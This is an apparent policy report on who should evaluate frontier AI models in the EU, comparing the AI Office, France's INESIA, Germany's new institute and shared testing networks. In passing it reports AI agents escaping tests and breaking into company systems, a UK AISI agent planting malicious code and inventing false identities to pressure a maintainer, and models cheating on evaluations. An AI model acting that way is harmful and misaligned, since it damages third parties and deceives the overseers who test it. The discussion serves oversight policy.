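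The companies may also dispute the Office's authority over these incidents, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before release. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, say the Act does not cover the testing phase and want to close the gap. According to Boursorama, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told AFP that the Act can apply even during testing if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, notes that lawyers contest the Act's reach. Bloomberg's sources suggest treating the escapes instead as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If a court rejected both readings, the Office would lose its power to compel answers about the incidents that have taken up most of its attention.

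### The open letter of November 2026

In November, three non-profit organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote an open letter to the European Council, where the leaders of the member states meet. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them, along with researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they argue that systemic risk rose sharply in 2026 as Mythos and other models became capable of dangerous cyberattacks and AI systems attacked European computer networks.

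The signatories want the Commission to follow its information requests with its full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. A company that expects nothing worse than another request has little reason to answer the first one fully.

They also want the EU to be able to check developers' claims about, for example, their use of computing power and their evaluation results. The Act presumes systemic risk based on the computing power used to train a model, and the developer makes the first count. To check an evaluation result, someone would have to know the settings and repeat at least some of the tests on the same version of the model. When UK AISI tested Mythos Preview, performance was still rising at the token limit, so a developer that chose a lower limit could honestly report weaker performance.

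The signatories also ask the EU to support a Technology Stability Board for AI, an international body that Canada has proposed. They say their measures would benefit European companies too.

The letter mainly calls for enforcement. Its demand for verification would strengthen the AI Office if the Office hired the testers itself, but a separate EU evaluation body could do the same checks.

### Whether developers tell a regulator less

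Pralle and colleagues' worry about Germany applies even more to the AI Office, because a company that volunteers a troubling test result is giving it to the body that can start proceedings over it. The company's lawyers will want to read every answer first and will probably remove whatever the law does not require. The AI Office would then probably not hear about early results, near misses and doubts among the staff, which are especially useful to a testing body.

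Some events since August fit this worry. Virkkunen said in November that the Office had received incident reports from OpenAI and Anthropic but had no full picture, and that it had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But she also offered another explanation, that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A friendlier relationship would not have helped the Office learn what a company had not noticed.

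However, Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies came forward even though the Commission would be able to fine them from 2 August. But they were already legally required to report serious incidents, so this is weak evidence of what they would share voluntarily.

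ENISA needed months of negotiations before it could test Mythos, Boursorama reports. This is weak evidence of how a regulator would fare, because ENISA cannot fine an AI developer and the US government had tightly restricted the model's distribution abroad.

The Office has some ways to reduce the problem. Incident reports are not admissions of guilt, the Act's confidentiality rules protect what companies submit, and external evaluators and whistleblowers can supply some of what a company leaves out. A testing body that relies on voluntary cooperation also depends on companies' goodwill, and UK AISI has reportedly had trouble getting models before release. Outsiders cannot compare what developers tell UK AISI with what they tell the AI Office, because most of it is confidential. On balance, the objection is a good reason for Europe to keep at least one testing body that does not enforce the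 law, but a weaker reason to take the lead away from the AI Office, because only a regulator can compel a company that will not cooperate voluntarily with anyone.

### Trade pressure

The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States. President Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could raise tensions further. The Office has no independent board that could object if a commissioner delayed a justified case to protect a trade deal, and outsiders might never learn the reason for the delay.

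Supporters can reply that any single member state would be easier to intimidate. The Commission has also acted against American companies before. In July 2026, shortly before the Commission's AI powers began, the EU fined large technology companies billions of euros within about a week, according to AP. The information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic also went ahead.

But these requests place little burden on the companies, and a decision that limits the sale of an American model will be a harder test. Under centralised supervision, a concession by the Commission would also weaken enforcement in all 27 countries at once, whereas if one national institute gives in to pressure, the others can still publish their findings. The Scientific Panel offers some protection because its members can issue a qualified alert without the Commission's approval, but the Commission then decides how to respond.

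### Compliance checks and capability tracking

A compliance check establishes whether one developer has met its duties for one model, while capability tracking also has to cover models outside the legal category and models from companies that have done nothing wrong. An office staffed mainly by lawyers and case handlers could check compliance well and still be late to notice that freely available models had caught up with the previous year's most capable ones.

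The AI Office has started on the second job. In November it presented the Advisory Forum with a review of technological developments that covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to Uuk. It also plans to take part in a network on AI evaluation that UK AISI coordinates.

The AI Office's legal role helps it learn what developers expect. Each developer's Framework includes an estimate of when the company will have a model in a higher risk tier. By comparing these estimates, the Office could see what several competing companies privately expect, while a national institute would have to ask each company for the same information. The comparison would take some skill because the companies define their own tiers. The Code also requires developers to take account of relevant risk information that the Office sends them.

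Hands-on testing is still necessary. The European Commission says in its Action Plan that "regulatory action must be complemented by enhanced European evaluation capacities", and that its planned evaluation capacity should produce early warnings in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. Until that capacity exists, the AI Office will depend largely on tests that developers run or commission.

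## The case for national AI security institutes in the lead

National institutes could supply much of the independent testing that the AI Office lacks. If they led, they would decide which frontier models to test and which dangers to look for, and their own governments would see the results first. The AI Office would keep its legal powers but act largely on evidence from France, Germany and any other member state able to produce it.

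The main argument for putting national institutes in the lead is that the worst dangers of frontier AI are security threats, and national governments run Europe's security services. A test of whether a model could break into a power grid's control systems is most useful to people who know how those systems are defended, what hostile states have tried before and whom to call. Intelligence services, cybersecurity agencies and defence ministries have this knowledge. The EU treaties also leave national security to the member states.

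Speed is another reason. In November 2026 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) rated the threat to IT security as tense to critical for the first time, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Nutzung von Künstlicher Intelligenz verschärft Gefahr durch Cyberangriffe* (2026). Interior minister Alexander Dobrindt said defenders have less and less time to fix a known weakness before someone attacks it. A warning should reach grid operators sooner if the people who advise them and the people who test models work for the same government.

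A national institute can also study dangers that matter only to its own country. Pralle and colleagues point out that the AI Act defines systemic risk by a model's impact on the EU market and by harm that can spread widely, rather than by the exposure of a single member state. A model unusually good at attacking software used mainly in German hospitals might therefore be urgent for the German government but a low priority for Brussels.

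Finally, developers have worked with institutes that cannot fine them. The Decoder reports that UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos series and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release. OpenAI is also lobbying for a German institute and offers its experience from other countries, according to *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register. But a company may support an institute because it values good testing or because it prefers testers who cannot punish it, and its lobbying would look the same in both cases.

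### Why classified findings are hard to share

Some findings about a model are dangerous to disclose. A full record of how a model took over a network could help someone repeat the attack, and a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons may rely on secret government knowledge. A government is likely to classify such material, restricting it to people with a security clearance and a need to know.

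Within one country, a single set of rules covers clearances, secure computers and penalties for leaks. Sharing a sensitive finding with 26 other governments is harder. Intelligence services normally share secrets on condition that the recipient asks permission before passing them on, so a French institute that used British intelligence in a test would need Britain's consent before telling Poland. Each new recipient also adds a place where the finding could leak. Services therefore tend to share a summary without the technical details, although a defender may need those details to fix the flaw.

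The EU institutions can handle classified information, but they are still negotiating common rules for it. *Sicherheitsausschuss, 29./30. Juni 2026* (Rat der Europäischen Union, 2026), the page for a meeting of the Council's security committee, lists a revised draft of the personnel security rules for a proposed regulation covering all EU institutions and agencies. According to Deutschlandfunk, the Commission confirmed in November that attackers had used AI in a cyberattack against it. Supporters of national leadership can cite the attack as a reason to keep secrets with national governments, but it does not show that national ministries are safer. The BSI's president said at the time that many organisations overestimate the security of their own networks.

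The argument from secrecy is sound but covers only part of the work. UK AISI published its main results on Mythos, and a regulator often needs to know only that a model has passed a dangerous threshold, which an unclassified summary can convey. A national institute does not automatically have access to secrets either. Bitkom, Germany's main digital industry association, says in *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) that the country needs a new law to open classified material to its institute, and expects this only in the medium term. The BSI staff at the institute can probably work with such material already, but a newly hired AI researcher without clearance would have little more access in Berlin than in Brussels.

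### Who wants national leadership

Few people argue for this view in full. Grimm comes closest, but he is more interested in how governments use frontier models than in how they supervise them. He writes that America's National Security Agency uses Mythos for cyberattacks, while there is no public evidence that Europe's armed forces or security services use such models. He wants national institutes to build lasting relationships with American developers, which could lead to secure copies of their models running inside each country on computers cut off from the internet. He compares this to Britain's Trident nuclear weapons, which Britain controls but the United States helps to maintain.

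This gives a government a strong reason to want its own institute. It also creates a conflict of interest, because an institute negotiating access to a model for its country's army has a reason not to publish a damaging report on the model's developer.

Others want strong national institutes but do not ask the AI Office to take a smaller role. Pralle and colleagues see a role for national capacity alongside the EU's, and Bitkom wants the German institute to coordinate closely with the AI Office. KIRA, a German non-profit centre on AI risks, lobbies for an independent scientific institute, not a regulator, to study AI threats to national security, according to the Lobbyregister's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

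France and Germany have set up institutes without claiming the lead. The German government presents its institute as a complement to the AI Act, and France has given its institute the job of helping national regulators apply the Act. Both governments could use their institutes under any of the four views.

### France's INESIA

France founded INESIA in February 2025. LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA* names the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise and the prime minister's general secretariat for defence and national security as the bodies that steer it. The institute therefore answers both to officials who promote French business and to those who protect the country.

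INESIA has four members: ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency; Inria, the national research institute for digital science; LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory; and PEReN, a government office that gives regulators technical help with digital platforms. France did not create a separate legal entity for them (Wählisch, 2026, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*). INESIA could therefore begin with experienced staff, but it has to agree its work with four organisations that have other jobs to do.

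Its roadmap for 2026 and 2027 contains eleven projects. Four of them support regulation:

- giving evaluation tools to the national regulators that will apply the AI Act, of which France has at least 16;
- holding quarterly meetings to keep the members informed about how the Act is being applied;
- building an open-source library for testing software that detects AI-generated text, images, sound and video;
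- developing ways to test the cybersecurity of AI systems and of security products that use AI, a project called SEPIA that ANSSI has led since 2025.

Three more projects concern systemic risks, AI agents and France's place in the international network of AI institutes. LeMagIT observes that for the most serious risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, outsiders generally have to rely on what developers say about their own models. As a counterweight, INESIA plans to identify the most relevant research, assess methods for reducing the risks and assemble test data. It then plans to do the same for agents.

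The remaining projects include open competitions on specific evaluation tasks, annual scientific meetings, and the software and hardware for running tests. The software and hardware may matter most for frontier AI, because INESIA cannot test models on a large scale without them.

Most of this programme would be useful even if France never got access to an unreleased American model. That makes it realistic, but it also means INESIA is preparing to test frontier models more than it is leading the field. LeMagIT reports that the government has given no public dates for the most important results.

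### Germany's institute

Germany's National Security Council, which Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs, decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an AI security institute. Germans had been debating whether attackers could use Mythos against the country's financial system, according to Wählisch, and the government at first had no access to the model. dpa-AFX's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse* reports that Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger wanted world-class experts who could quickly test new models such as Mythos and advise the government. He named UK AISI as an example to follow.

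The institute, now called AISI Deutschland, began work in Berlin on 31 August and for now relies on two existing authorities. According to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*, the BSI is responsible for "security", meaning protection against attacks and misuse, and the Federal Network Agency for "safety", which covers unintended errors, such as a medical AI overlooking a tumour. Incidents involving AI agents can fall under both. When models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real companies' systems during tests, the break-ins were both unintended errors and cyberattacks, so both authorities would have a claim to investigate them.

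The institute has a broad mandate to assess the opportunities and risks of advanced models for Germany, strengthen the country's resilience, advise the government and work towards common international standards. Pralle and colleagues report that it should also pass security findings to businesses and civil society. They add that the government plans to enlarge the institute and have it cover more subjects in a second phase, but has not said exactly how far.

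Bitkom wants the institute to study only frontier models and four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. The institute would leave employment, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics to other bodies. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence disagree, according to Wählisch, and want it to cover privacy, ethics and the use of AI in areas such as healthcare and policing. Bitkom's narrower scope would suit frontier monitoring better, because a new institute with few specialists and a broad scope could easily spend its first years on ordinary AI products.

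The institute's permanent legal form is also open, and in July the government said it could not yet give details. Pralle and colleagues favour a GmbH, a limited company that the federal government would own. Their example is SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, which is a GmbH and has its own law giving it more freedom over pay and budgets. Parliament would have to pass similar exemptions for the institute, because the GmbH form alone would not provide that freedom. The form also would not make the institute independent of ministers, since the government could appoint its director and issue instructions.

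Berlin is the institute's seat for the first phase only. Saarland and Bavaria had campaigned for the institute, and Saarland's economy minister said the state would try again in the second phase. Pralle and colleagues prefer Berlin for both phases because the institute will often have to advise ministries at short notice, sometimes with classified material.

Bitkom advises the government to follow the British model as closely as possible, but the government has so far departed from that advice in two ways. Bitkom wants an organisation that works like a technology start-up inside government, whereas AISI Deutschland has begun as a joint project of two established authorities. Bitkom also wants one ministry clearly in charge, preferably the digital ministry, but that ministry shares the lead with the interior ministry. Bitkom has an interest of its own, since it says its members include nearly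 all the big global technology companies, and the institute could test some of them.

By late 2026 the institute was working but still small. In October the government told parliament that the BSI was in contact with Anthropic about Mythos but had not tested the model itself, according to mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung*. The government also had no plans for a separate report on the overall risks of generative AI, although Bitkom sees regular reports on frontier AI as one of the institute's core tasks.

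On 13 November the Bundestag first debated a motion from the opposition Greens to turn the institute into a capable and independent testing body, then referred it to committee, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026). A debate about Mythos had led Germany to set up the institute, but months later one of the two authorities behind it still had not tested Mythos, either because it could not or because it had not chosen to. This counts against the idea that being a national security body is enough to get access.

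### The other member states

France and Germany appear to be the only member states with a dedicated institute for advanced AI. Bitkom lists nine countries that already had one in mid-2026, and France is the only EU member among them. Wählisch's list of comparable institutes adds India, Kenya and the EU itself, but no further member state. Both lists give only examples, and a smaller country may have a capable team under another name, so the lists do not prove that the other 25 member states have nothing.

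Some countries have bodies that could grow into the role. Spain set up an agency for the supervision of AI in 2023, but it is a regulator, so developers would be as reluctant to confide in it as in the AI Office. Every member state also has a cybersecurity authority, which could host a small testing team as the BSI does.

Other countries are much further behind. In April 2026, members of Austria's parliament asked why the government had still not named its authorities under the AI Act, eight months after the deadline (see the chancellor's reply, Stocker 2026). A government that is late in naming an authority the law requires is unlikely to build a voluntary institute soon. If national institutes took the lead, two countries would therefore do most of the testing for at least several years, and the others would rely on them.

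### What member states can copy from Britain

UK AISI is part of Britain's science and technology ministry. According to Bitkom, it has grown to more than 250 staff since 2023. They test models, study safeguards and advise the rest of the government. Its mandate is limited to research and advice.

Under a voluntary arrangement, a developer lets the institute examine a model before release and can use the findings to improve it. The developer can then mention the test in its own report. Wählisch objects that the developer need not disclose what the institute found, how it responded to the findings or whether the institute considered the response adequate, so readers may mistake the test for government approval.

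Bitkom argues that developers agree to give the British institute access to their models because they benefit from its skill. In its first eleven weeks, the British team recruited leading researchers, some from AI companies, and the prime minister helped persuade the first to join. The institute has since published at the main AI conferences and in the journal *Science*. If Bitkom is right, a government cannot get the same access just by copying the institute's mandate, because developers would have little reason to open their models to a weaker team.

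Most features of the British model are available to a member state, but EU law limits two of them:

| Feature of UK AISI | Can a member state copy it? |
|---|---|
| Research and advice without regulatory powers | Yes; EU law reserves enforcement of the model rules for the Commission anyway |
| Voluntary tests before release | Yes, if the developer agrees |
| Freedom to hire foreigners and pay above normal rates | Largely; Germany would need special legislation on pay |
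| Closeness to ministers and security agencies | Yes |
| Distance from regulators | Only in part; national authorities can ask the Commission to act against a developer |
| A government that could make testing compulsory | Probably not as a general rule; narrow security orders may be possible |

The last row of the table matters if voluntary cooperation breaks down. Britain's parliament could pass a law requiring developers to submit their models, and developers know this when they negotiate. A similar law in a member state would probably conflict with the AI Act. However, a developer that turns away a German institute may still have to open the same model to the AI Office, an advantage Britain lacks.

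That threat helps the institute only if developers believe that a refusal could have consequences in Brussels. But they may stop confiding in the institute if they believe it also passes its findings to Brussels. An institute could avoid this by telling the AI Office which models it has been unable to test, without sharing what it learned from the others.

Wählisch warns that an institute that relies on developers' goodwill may lose access to a developer's next model if it criticises that developer too forcefully. UK AISI also accepts help from the industry. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to provide it with extra computing capacity, partly to test AI agents, according to trend's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK*. Nvidia has an interest in the results because it sells chips to the companies whose models the institute tests.

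An accident at UK AISI in July 2026 is a further reason for caution in copying it. One of its agents tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented false identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had given the agent internet access and was not actively watching it. To their credit, its staff discovered the problem and made it public, but Wählisch wants Germany to have an independent process for reviewing such incidents. National institutes would need such a process even more if they led, because each new institute would be another place where such an accident could happen.

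### Repeated requests, unequal protection and national interests

If many national governments followed France and Germany, a developer could receive a dozen requests to test the same model, each with its own contract, security rules and technical questions. Because these requests are voluntary, the developer would probably accept a few, mostly from large countries with good testers, and refuse the rest, in effect choosing its own examiners. Wählisch also foresees competing assessments and confusion about who must respond to a serious threat.

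Some repetition is useful, however, because a second team may find an ability that the first missed. The EU also has only two institutes, so the number of requests is not yet a problem, though it could become one.

Unequal protection is a more serious problem, and one that supporters of the AI Office also stress. Pralle and colleagues write that even Germany will depend heavily on what foreign partners are willing to share until it builds its own capacity. A small state with no plans for an institute would remain dependent.

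Supporters can reply that institutes may publish some findings and share the rest with trusted partners, and the German institute's mandate includes cooperation with European partners. They can add that the AI Office's legal powers would still protect everyone. But the AI Office would then be most member states' main source of protection, which is a strong reason not to reduce it to a supporting role.

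Rivalry between the large states is a more speculative danger. France and Germany could compete for early access to American models, and a developer might offer it to whichever government was friendlier on regulation. INESIA's roadmap includes a separate project on France's standing among the world's AI institutes. But there is more evidence of cooperation so far, since the German institute was in contact with its French counterpart by early August.

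The conflict of interest over national AI companies is easier to document. Grimm reports that the French government intends to use models from Mistral, France's leading AI developer, and INESIA answers in part to the directorate that promotes French business. Germany's digital ministry, which co-leads the German institute, also ran a government taskforce that wants to triple the number of AI start-ups by 2030, according to dpa-AFX's *'Zeitfenster schließt sich bald'* (2026). When the institute opened, Dobrindt said it would provide a basis for Germany to catch up internationally in AI, even though it is supposed to look for dangers.

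An institute without regulatory powers cannot approve a national company's product, but it can decline to test it or delay an awkward report. A change of government can also shift its priorities. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed America's AI Safety Institute and gave more weight to innovation and American competitiveness. To guard against such pressures, Wählisch recommends stable funding, open research priorities and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings.

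The AI Office has a similar conflict of interest, since it also promotes European AI. For now, such conflicts should do little to distort tests of the most capable models, because no French or German company makes them. They would matter much more if France tested Mistral's models, so a German test of those models would be more convincing.

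## The case for a network that shares the work

The AI Office can compel developers but had announced no model tests by early December 2026. National institutes work close to their countries' security services but cannot compel anyone. In a network, the institutes would test models, the AI Office would enforce the AI Act, and they would share results under rules agreed in advance.

The network would not require a treaty change, and probably not a change to the AI Act, since nothing in the Act prevents institutes from testing by agreement or the AI Office from using their findings. The institutes and the AI Office would still need to agree on who tests what, what they pass on and how quickly.

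Members of a network could also check one another. If the AI Office and an institute have both seen a result, neither can quietly drop it to protect a trade deal or its access to the next model.

The drawback is divided responsibility. If the network missed a danger, an institute could blame the AI Office for withholding an incident report, and the Office could blame the institute for testing too late. The network would also be small. Its main members inside the EU would at first be the AI Office and the French and German institutes, since no other member state appears to have one. That would make it easy to organise but leave it short of testers.

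### The Franco-German declaration of July 2026

France and Germany took a first step at a joint cabinet meeting in Brühl on 17 July 2026. The conclusions of the Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026) announced "future collaboration" between INESIA and its German counterpart, which are to share best practices, knowledge and expertise. The two countries also promised to "contribute to European efforts in this field". The passage is three sentences long and does not mention the AI Office, a project or funding.

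A separate joint declaration, which followed a meeting between the digital ministers, Karsten Wildberger and Anne Le Hénanff, gives more detail. According to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, the German parties are the digital ministry, the interior ministry and the new institute. The French parties are the general secretariat for defence and national security and the directorate for enterprise, which together steer INESIA. The two governments call control over the consequences of frontier AI fundamental to national and international security. The ministers also discussed Mythos's cyber capabilities.

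France and Germany intend to strengthen the AI Office's expertise, although the Office is not a party to their cooperation, according to Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026). That could mean anything from lending staff to advising on methods, and it does not commit either country's institute to hand over test results. The two governments also plan to promote their cooperation in the EU, NATO and the United Nations.

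Alliancy notes that the declaration gives no details of operational projects or funding. MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026) reports that certain projects are "already in the works", but describes their purpose as a shared voice in the global AI market, which sounds more like industrial policy than testing. The declaration's stated aim is to deepen institutional cooperation and support mutual development. Germany and the United Kingdom used almost the same words in a statement published by the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, so the wording is weak evidence of what Paris and Berlin will do together.

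The cabinet's conclusions are more specific about building frontier AI than about testing it. They describe a European Frontier AI initiative. France and Germany want to set up the entities responsible for it "in the very short term", and they expected a third member state to join by the end of the summer. If the initiative produces a capable model, both countries will have a stake in its success, even though their own institutes ought to test it. A network should decide before then who else would lead that evaluation.

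### Four levels of engagement

Thurnherr and colleagues propose a way to decide how closely two bodies should work together on each task. They wrote for the AI Office and UK AISI in March 2025, but suggest that other groups of institutes could use the same framework. It has four levels:

- Collaboration means that staff from both bodies work on a common problem together. It suits urgent work that involves few secrets or that neither body could do alone.
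- Coordination means that each body does its own work but adapts it to the other's, so that the results fit together and nobody repeats a test needlessly. It makes sense where one body has a special skill and the security risks are low.
- Communication means sharing information without expecting the other body to change its plans.
- Separation means working alone, because the information is sensitive, the priorities differ or joint work would cost more than it is worth.

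The AI Office and the national institutes could work more closely on some tasks than the AI Office and UK AISI. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend only communication for risk monitoring and incident reporting, partly because the EU and Britain may define an incident differently. Within the EU, the AI Act supplies one definition. Testers are also scarce enough that the AI Office and the institutes should divide the tracking of capabilities among themselves instead of merely comparing notes afterwards. Applied to them, the framework might look like this:

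| Task | Level | What the AI Office and the institutes would do |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking capabilities | Coordination | Follow different risks or groups of models and report on a common scale |
| Testing released models | Collaboration | Run joint tests and recognise one another's results |
| Testing unreleased models | Coordination | Agree which institute asks the developer for access |
| Testing with classified knowledge | Separation | The institute works alone and passes on an unclassified conclusion |
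| Supervising developers | Separation | The AI Office alone decides whether a developer has complied |
| Collecting incident reports | Communication | The AI Office shares what the law allows, and the institutes look for patterns |
| Warning | Coordination | Use the same scale of severity, while each body warns the organisations it knows |

Joint tests of released models are the easiest place to start, because anyone can obtain the models and the results need not contain secrets. Thurnherr and colleagues thought such tests would be promising once the AI Office had a technical unit, and pointed to UK AISI's joint tests with Japan, Singapore and the United States. The table understates how hard it is to share incident reports. The institutes have no formal role under the AI Act, so the AI Office would probably need the developer's consent or a clear legal basis to give them a full report.

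### Three ways to divide the testing

Thurnherr and colleagues call for "clear policies on who evaluates which systems" and for regular meetings to interpret results, but do not propose a rule for cases where two bodies still disagree. Such cases will arise because two competent teams can get different results from the same model if one gives it more time, better tools or fewer safeguards.

Only the Commission can decide what a result means for a developer's legal duties, however the network divides the work. But when test results conflict, the network has to decide which one to believe. A successful attack is much stronger evidence that a model is dangerous than a failed attack is that it is harmless, since the failed attack might have succeeded with a larger budget. The exception is when the model cheated on the test, as UK AISI has seen models do. A sensible rule would be to act on the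 more worrying result until a repeat of the test explains the difference.

The network could divide the work by risk area. For example, one institute would test every model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and another for its usefulness to someone making a biological weapon. Each would develop deep expertise, and its results for different models would be easy to compare because the same team ran the same tests. If results conflicted, the institute in charge of that risk would decide which one the network should accept.

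France and Germany are not an ideal pair for sharing the work, because both institutes include a national cybersecurity agency and neither has a founding member that specialises in biology. UK AISI could help, since Thurnherr and colleagues credit it with great progress on tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. But Britain has no duty to do the EU's testing. Some incidents, such as the escapes of AI agents from tests, also involve more than one kind of risk, so two institutes might both claim a case or each leave it to the other.

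The network could instead appoint a lead evaluator for each model. The developer would then deal with one institute under one contract, and the institute would know the model well enough to notice small changes between versions. But each institute would need experts on every danger, which neither can expect to have soon. Developers might also lobby for the institute they thought most lenient, so the AI Board would be a better choice to propose the pairings. It should not assign Mistral's models to France. If a finding is challenged, a third team, perhaps from the Scientific Panel, could repeat the disputed test and decide, because the lead evaluator should not judge its own work.

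Dividing the work by stage would best fit each body's legal powers. The institutes would test models before release, when the AI Office may struggle to demand access. They could only advise against a launch, and the developer would make the final decision. The AI Office would take over after release, and its results would prevail over any earlier ones that differed.

This design would also waste effort. The AI Office would have to build a second team to cover the same risks, and the people who knew the model best would hand it over just as the public began to use it. The two teams might also test different versions of the model, since a developer can add safeguards shortly before release. Dividing the work by risk area makes better use of a small number of specialists, provided that someone covers biology.

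### Example: one model tested by risk area

Suppose the German institute leads on cyberattacks, the French one leads on loss of control, and UK AISI has agreed to help with biology. An American developer notifies the Commission of a new model and plans to release it in eight weeks. The AI Office tells the developer which institutes to contact, and the developer uses a secure connection to give all three access to the model with its safeguards switched off.

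The German team directs the model to attack a simulated company network ten times, and it takes over the network in four attempts. The French team runs the same simulation as part of its own work, and the model never succeeds. The teams compare settings and find that the French team allowed the model only a fifth as many tokens. The French team repeats the test with the larger budget, and the model succeeds three times. As the lead on cyberattacks, the German institute records that the model can take over a weakly defended network.

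The German institute then writes three versions of its findings. It classifies the full record of the attacks and keeps it in Berlin. It sends the developer a technical report so the company can improve its safeguards before release. It sends the AI Office and all member states a short summary of the test, its settings, the success rate and the team's confidence in the result.

The AI Office compares this summary with the developer's Model Report. If the developer reported no successful takeovers, the Office can ask why, and it can evaluate the model itself if the answer is poor. The Office would be wise to repeat the test before ordering a restriction, because a developer could challenge a decision based on classified evidence it had never seen, and a court might well side with the developer.

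The plan fails if the developer refuses to give the institutes access, or agrees only on condition that nothing reaches the AI Office.

### What sharing would require

Confidentiality rules have to deal with that second problem. Sharing only general findings, as Pralle and colleagues suggest for Germany, would reassure developers but give the AI Office little to act on. As a middle course, an institute could tell developers in advance exactly what it will send the AI Office. For example, it could promise to report only models that cross an agreed danger threshold, and only after the developer has had a few weeks to fix the problem.

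Some developers might still refuse, but those that have signed the Code of Practice would give up less than it seems, because they already have to send the AI Office any available reports from external evaluators. If an institute counts as an external evaluator, which seems likely, a signatory would have to pass on the institute's report anyway. The network should settle whether it counts before the first test, because a developer that learned of this duty afterwards would have good reason to feel misled.

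Classified findings are hard to share, so an institute should write an unclassified summary alongside the full record. If it waits until another government asks, officials will have to argue about each sentence while the danger grows.

Common test protocols are easier to agree on. A protocol has to specify the model version, safeguards, tools, token budget and number of attempts, and include a check for cheating. The network could publish all of this, but it should keep the test tasks secret. A developer that obtained them could train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make the results worthless.

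Even with a common protocol, two teams may get different results. Measurement laboratories deal with this by testing the same sample at several sites and comparing the readings. The institutes could do the same with a model that is already public. LNE, the measurement laboratory within INESIA, would be a natural organiser. Such comparisons would show how much of a measured difference between two models comes from the testers rather than the models. Until the institutes know this, accepting one another's results unchecked would be risky.

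The other 25 member states also need a role. They could receive every summary through the AI Board at the same time as France and Germany, and have a right to request tests for risks that particularly concern them, such as an attack on software their hospitals use. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that the AI Office and UK AISI jointly pay for researchers who rotate between them, and a network could offer similar places to staff from countries without an institute. Without such rights, small states would be better off with the AI Office in the lead, since it at least works for all of them.

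### The international network of institutes

AI safety institutes already cooperate beyond the EU. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the AI Office representing the EU. According to the European Commission, the members planned a joint testing trial that would eventually lead to "complementary testing", in which they would divide the work. The AI Office also coordinated a joint statement with the United Kingdom on how to assess the risks of advanced AI.

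By March 2025, UK AISI had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office none, according to Thurnherr and colleagues, so the Office was helping to write the common methods before it had tested any models. The Office has since committed to the evaluation network that UK AISI coordinates, The Record reports. Germany intends its institute to join the international network too, and Pralle and colleagues note that the institute was in contact with the AI Office by early August.

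An international network can supply protocols and opportunities to compare results, but it cannot decide which European institute tests which model or what the AI Office must do with the findings. The EU members would have to settle those matters themselves, and they would be unwise to rely on British coordination for work that EU law requires.

Governments and companies went further on 9 November 2026, when the French presidency published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). In the Dutch government's version, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. According to *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026), seven companies signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. They support independent tests for malicious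 use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory.

Such a directory could help countries without an institute, but the French presidency announced no timetable or penalties. The participants also do not all want the same system. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could monitor models in different ways.

### The Dublin meeting and what comes next

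Four days later, on 13 November, the EU's national leaders met informally in Dublin for their first in-depth discussion of AI. They heard from Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI. The leaders discussed cybersecurity and international cooperation on the safety of advanced systems, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). António Costa, who chairs their meetings as president of the European Council, said people would trust AI only with clear oversight. He also argued that the EU's experience with the AI Act meant it could help shape international standards.

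The leaders announced no decision on who should monitor frontier AI. Arab48's *قمة أوروبية تبحث تحديات الذكاء الاصطناعي واستثمارات بـ500 مليار يورو* (2026), citing *Le Monde*, reports that the meeting was not meant to produce immediate decisions. Much of the discussion concerned investment. Von der Leyen estimated that Europe needed at least €500 billion for its technological sovereignty. She also described plans for seven very large AI computing centres, for which the EU hopes to raise about €30 billion.

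The leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027 at Alden Biesen in Belgium, according to The Brussels Times, and AI's effect on society will be the main theme of a Social Summit later that year. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that von der Leyen promised an ambitious financing proposal for the next meeting, so financing may dominate the discussion again. France, Germany and the Commission could start a network without waiting for the other leaders, since the institutes' work is voluntary. But the February meeting would give the other 25 governments a good opportunity to ask what they would receive from it.

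## The case for a separate EU evaluation body

A separate EU evaluation body would bring testers from across the EU into one organisation responsible for its own results, whereas a network would divide that responsibility. The body would test frontier models for all 27 member states but could not fine developers or order them to change anything. The AI Office would enforce the AI Act, and national institutes would keep the tests that depend on secret intelligence.

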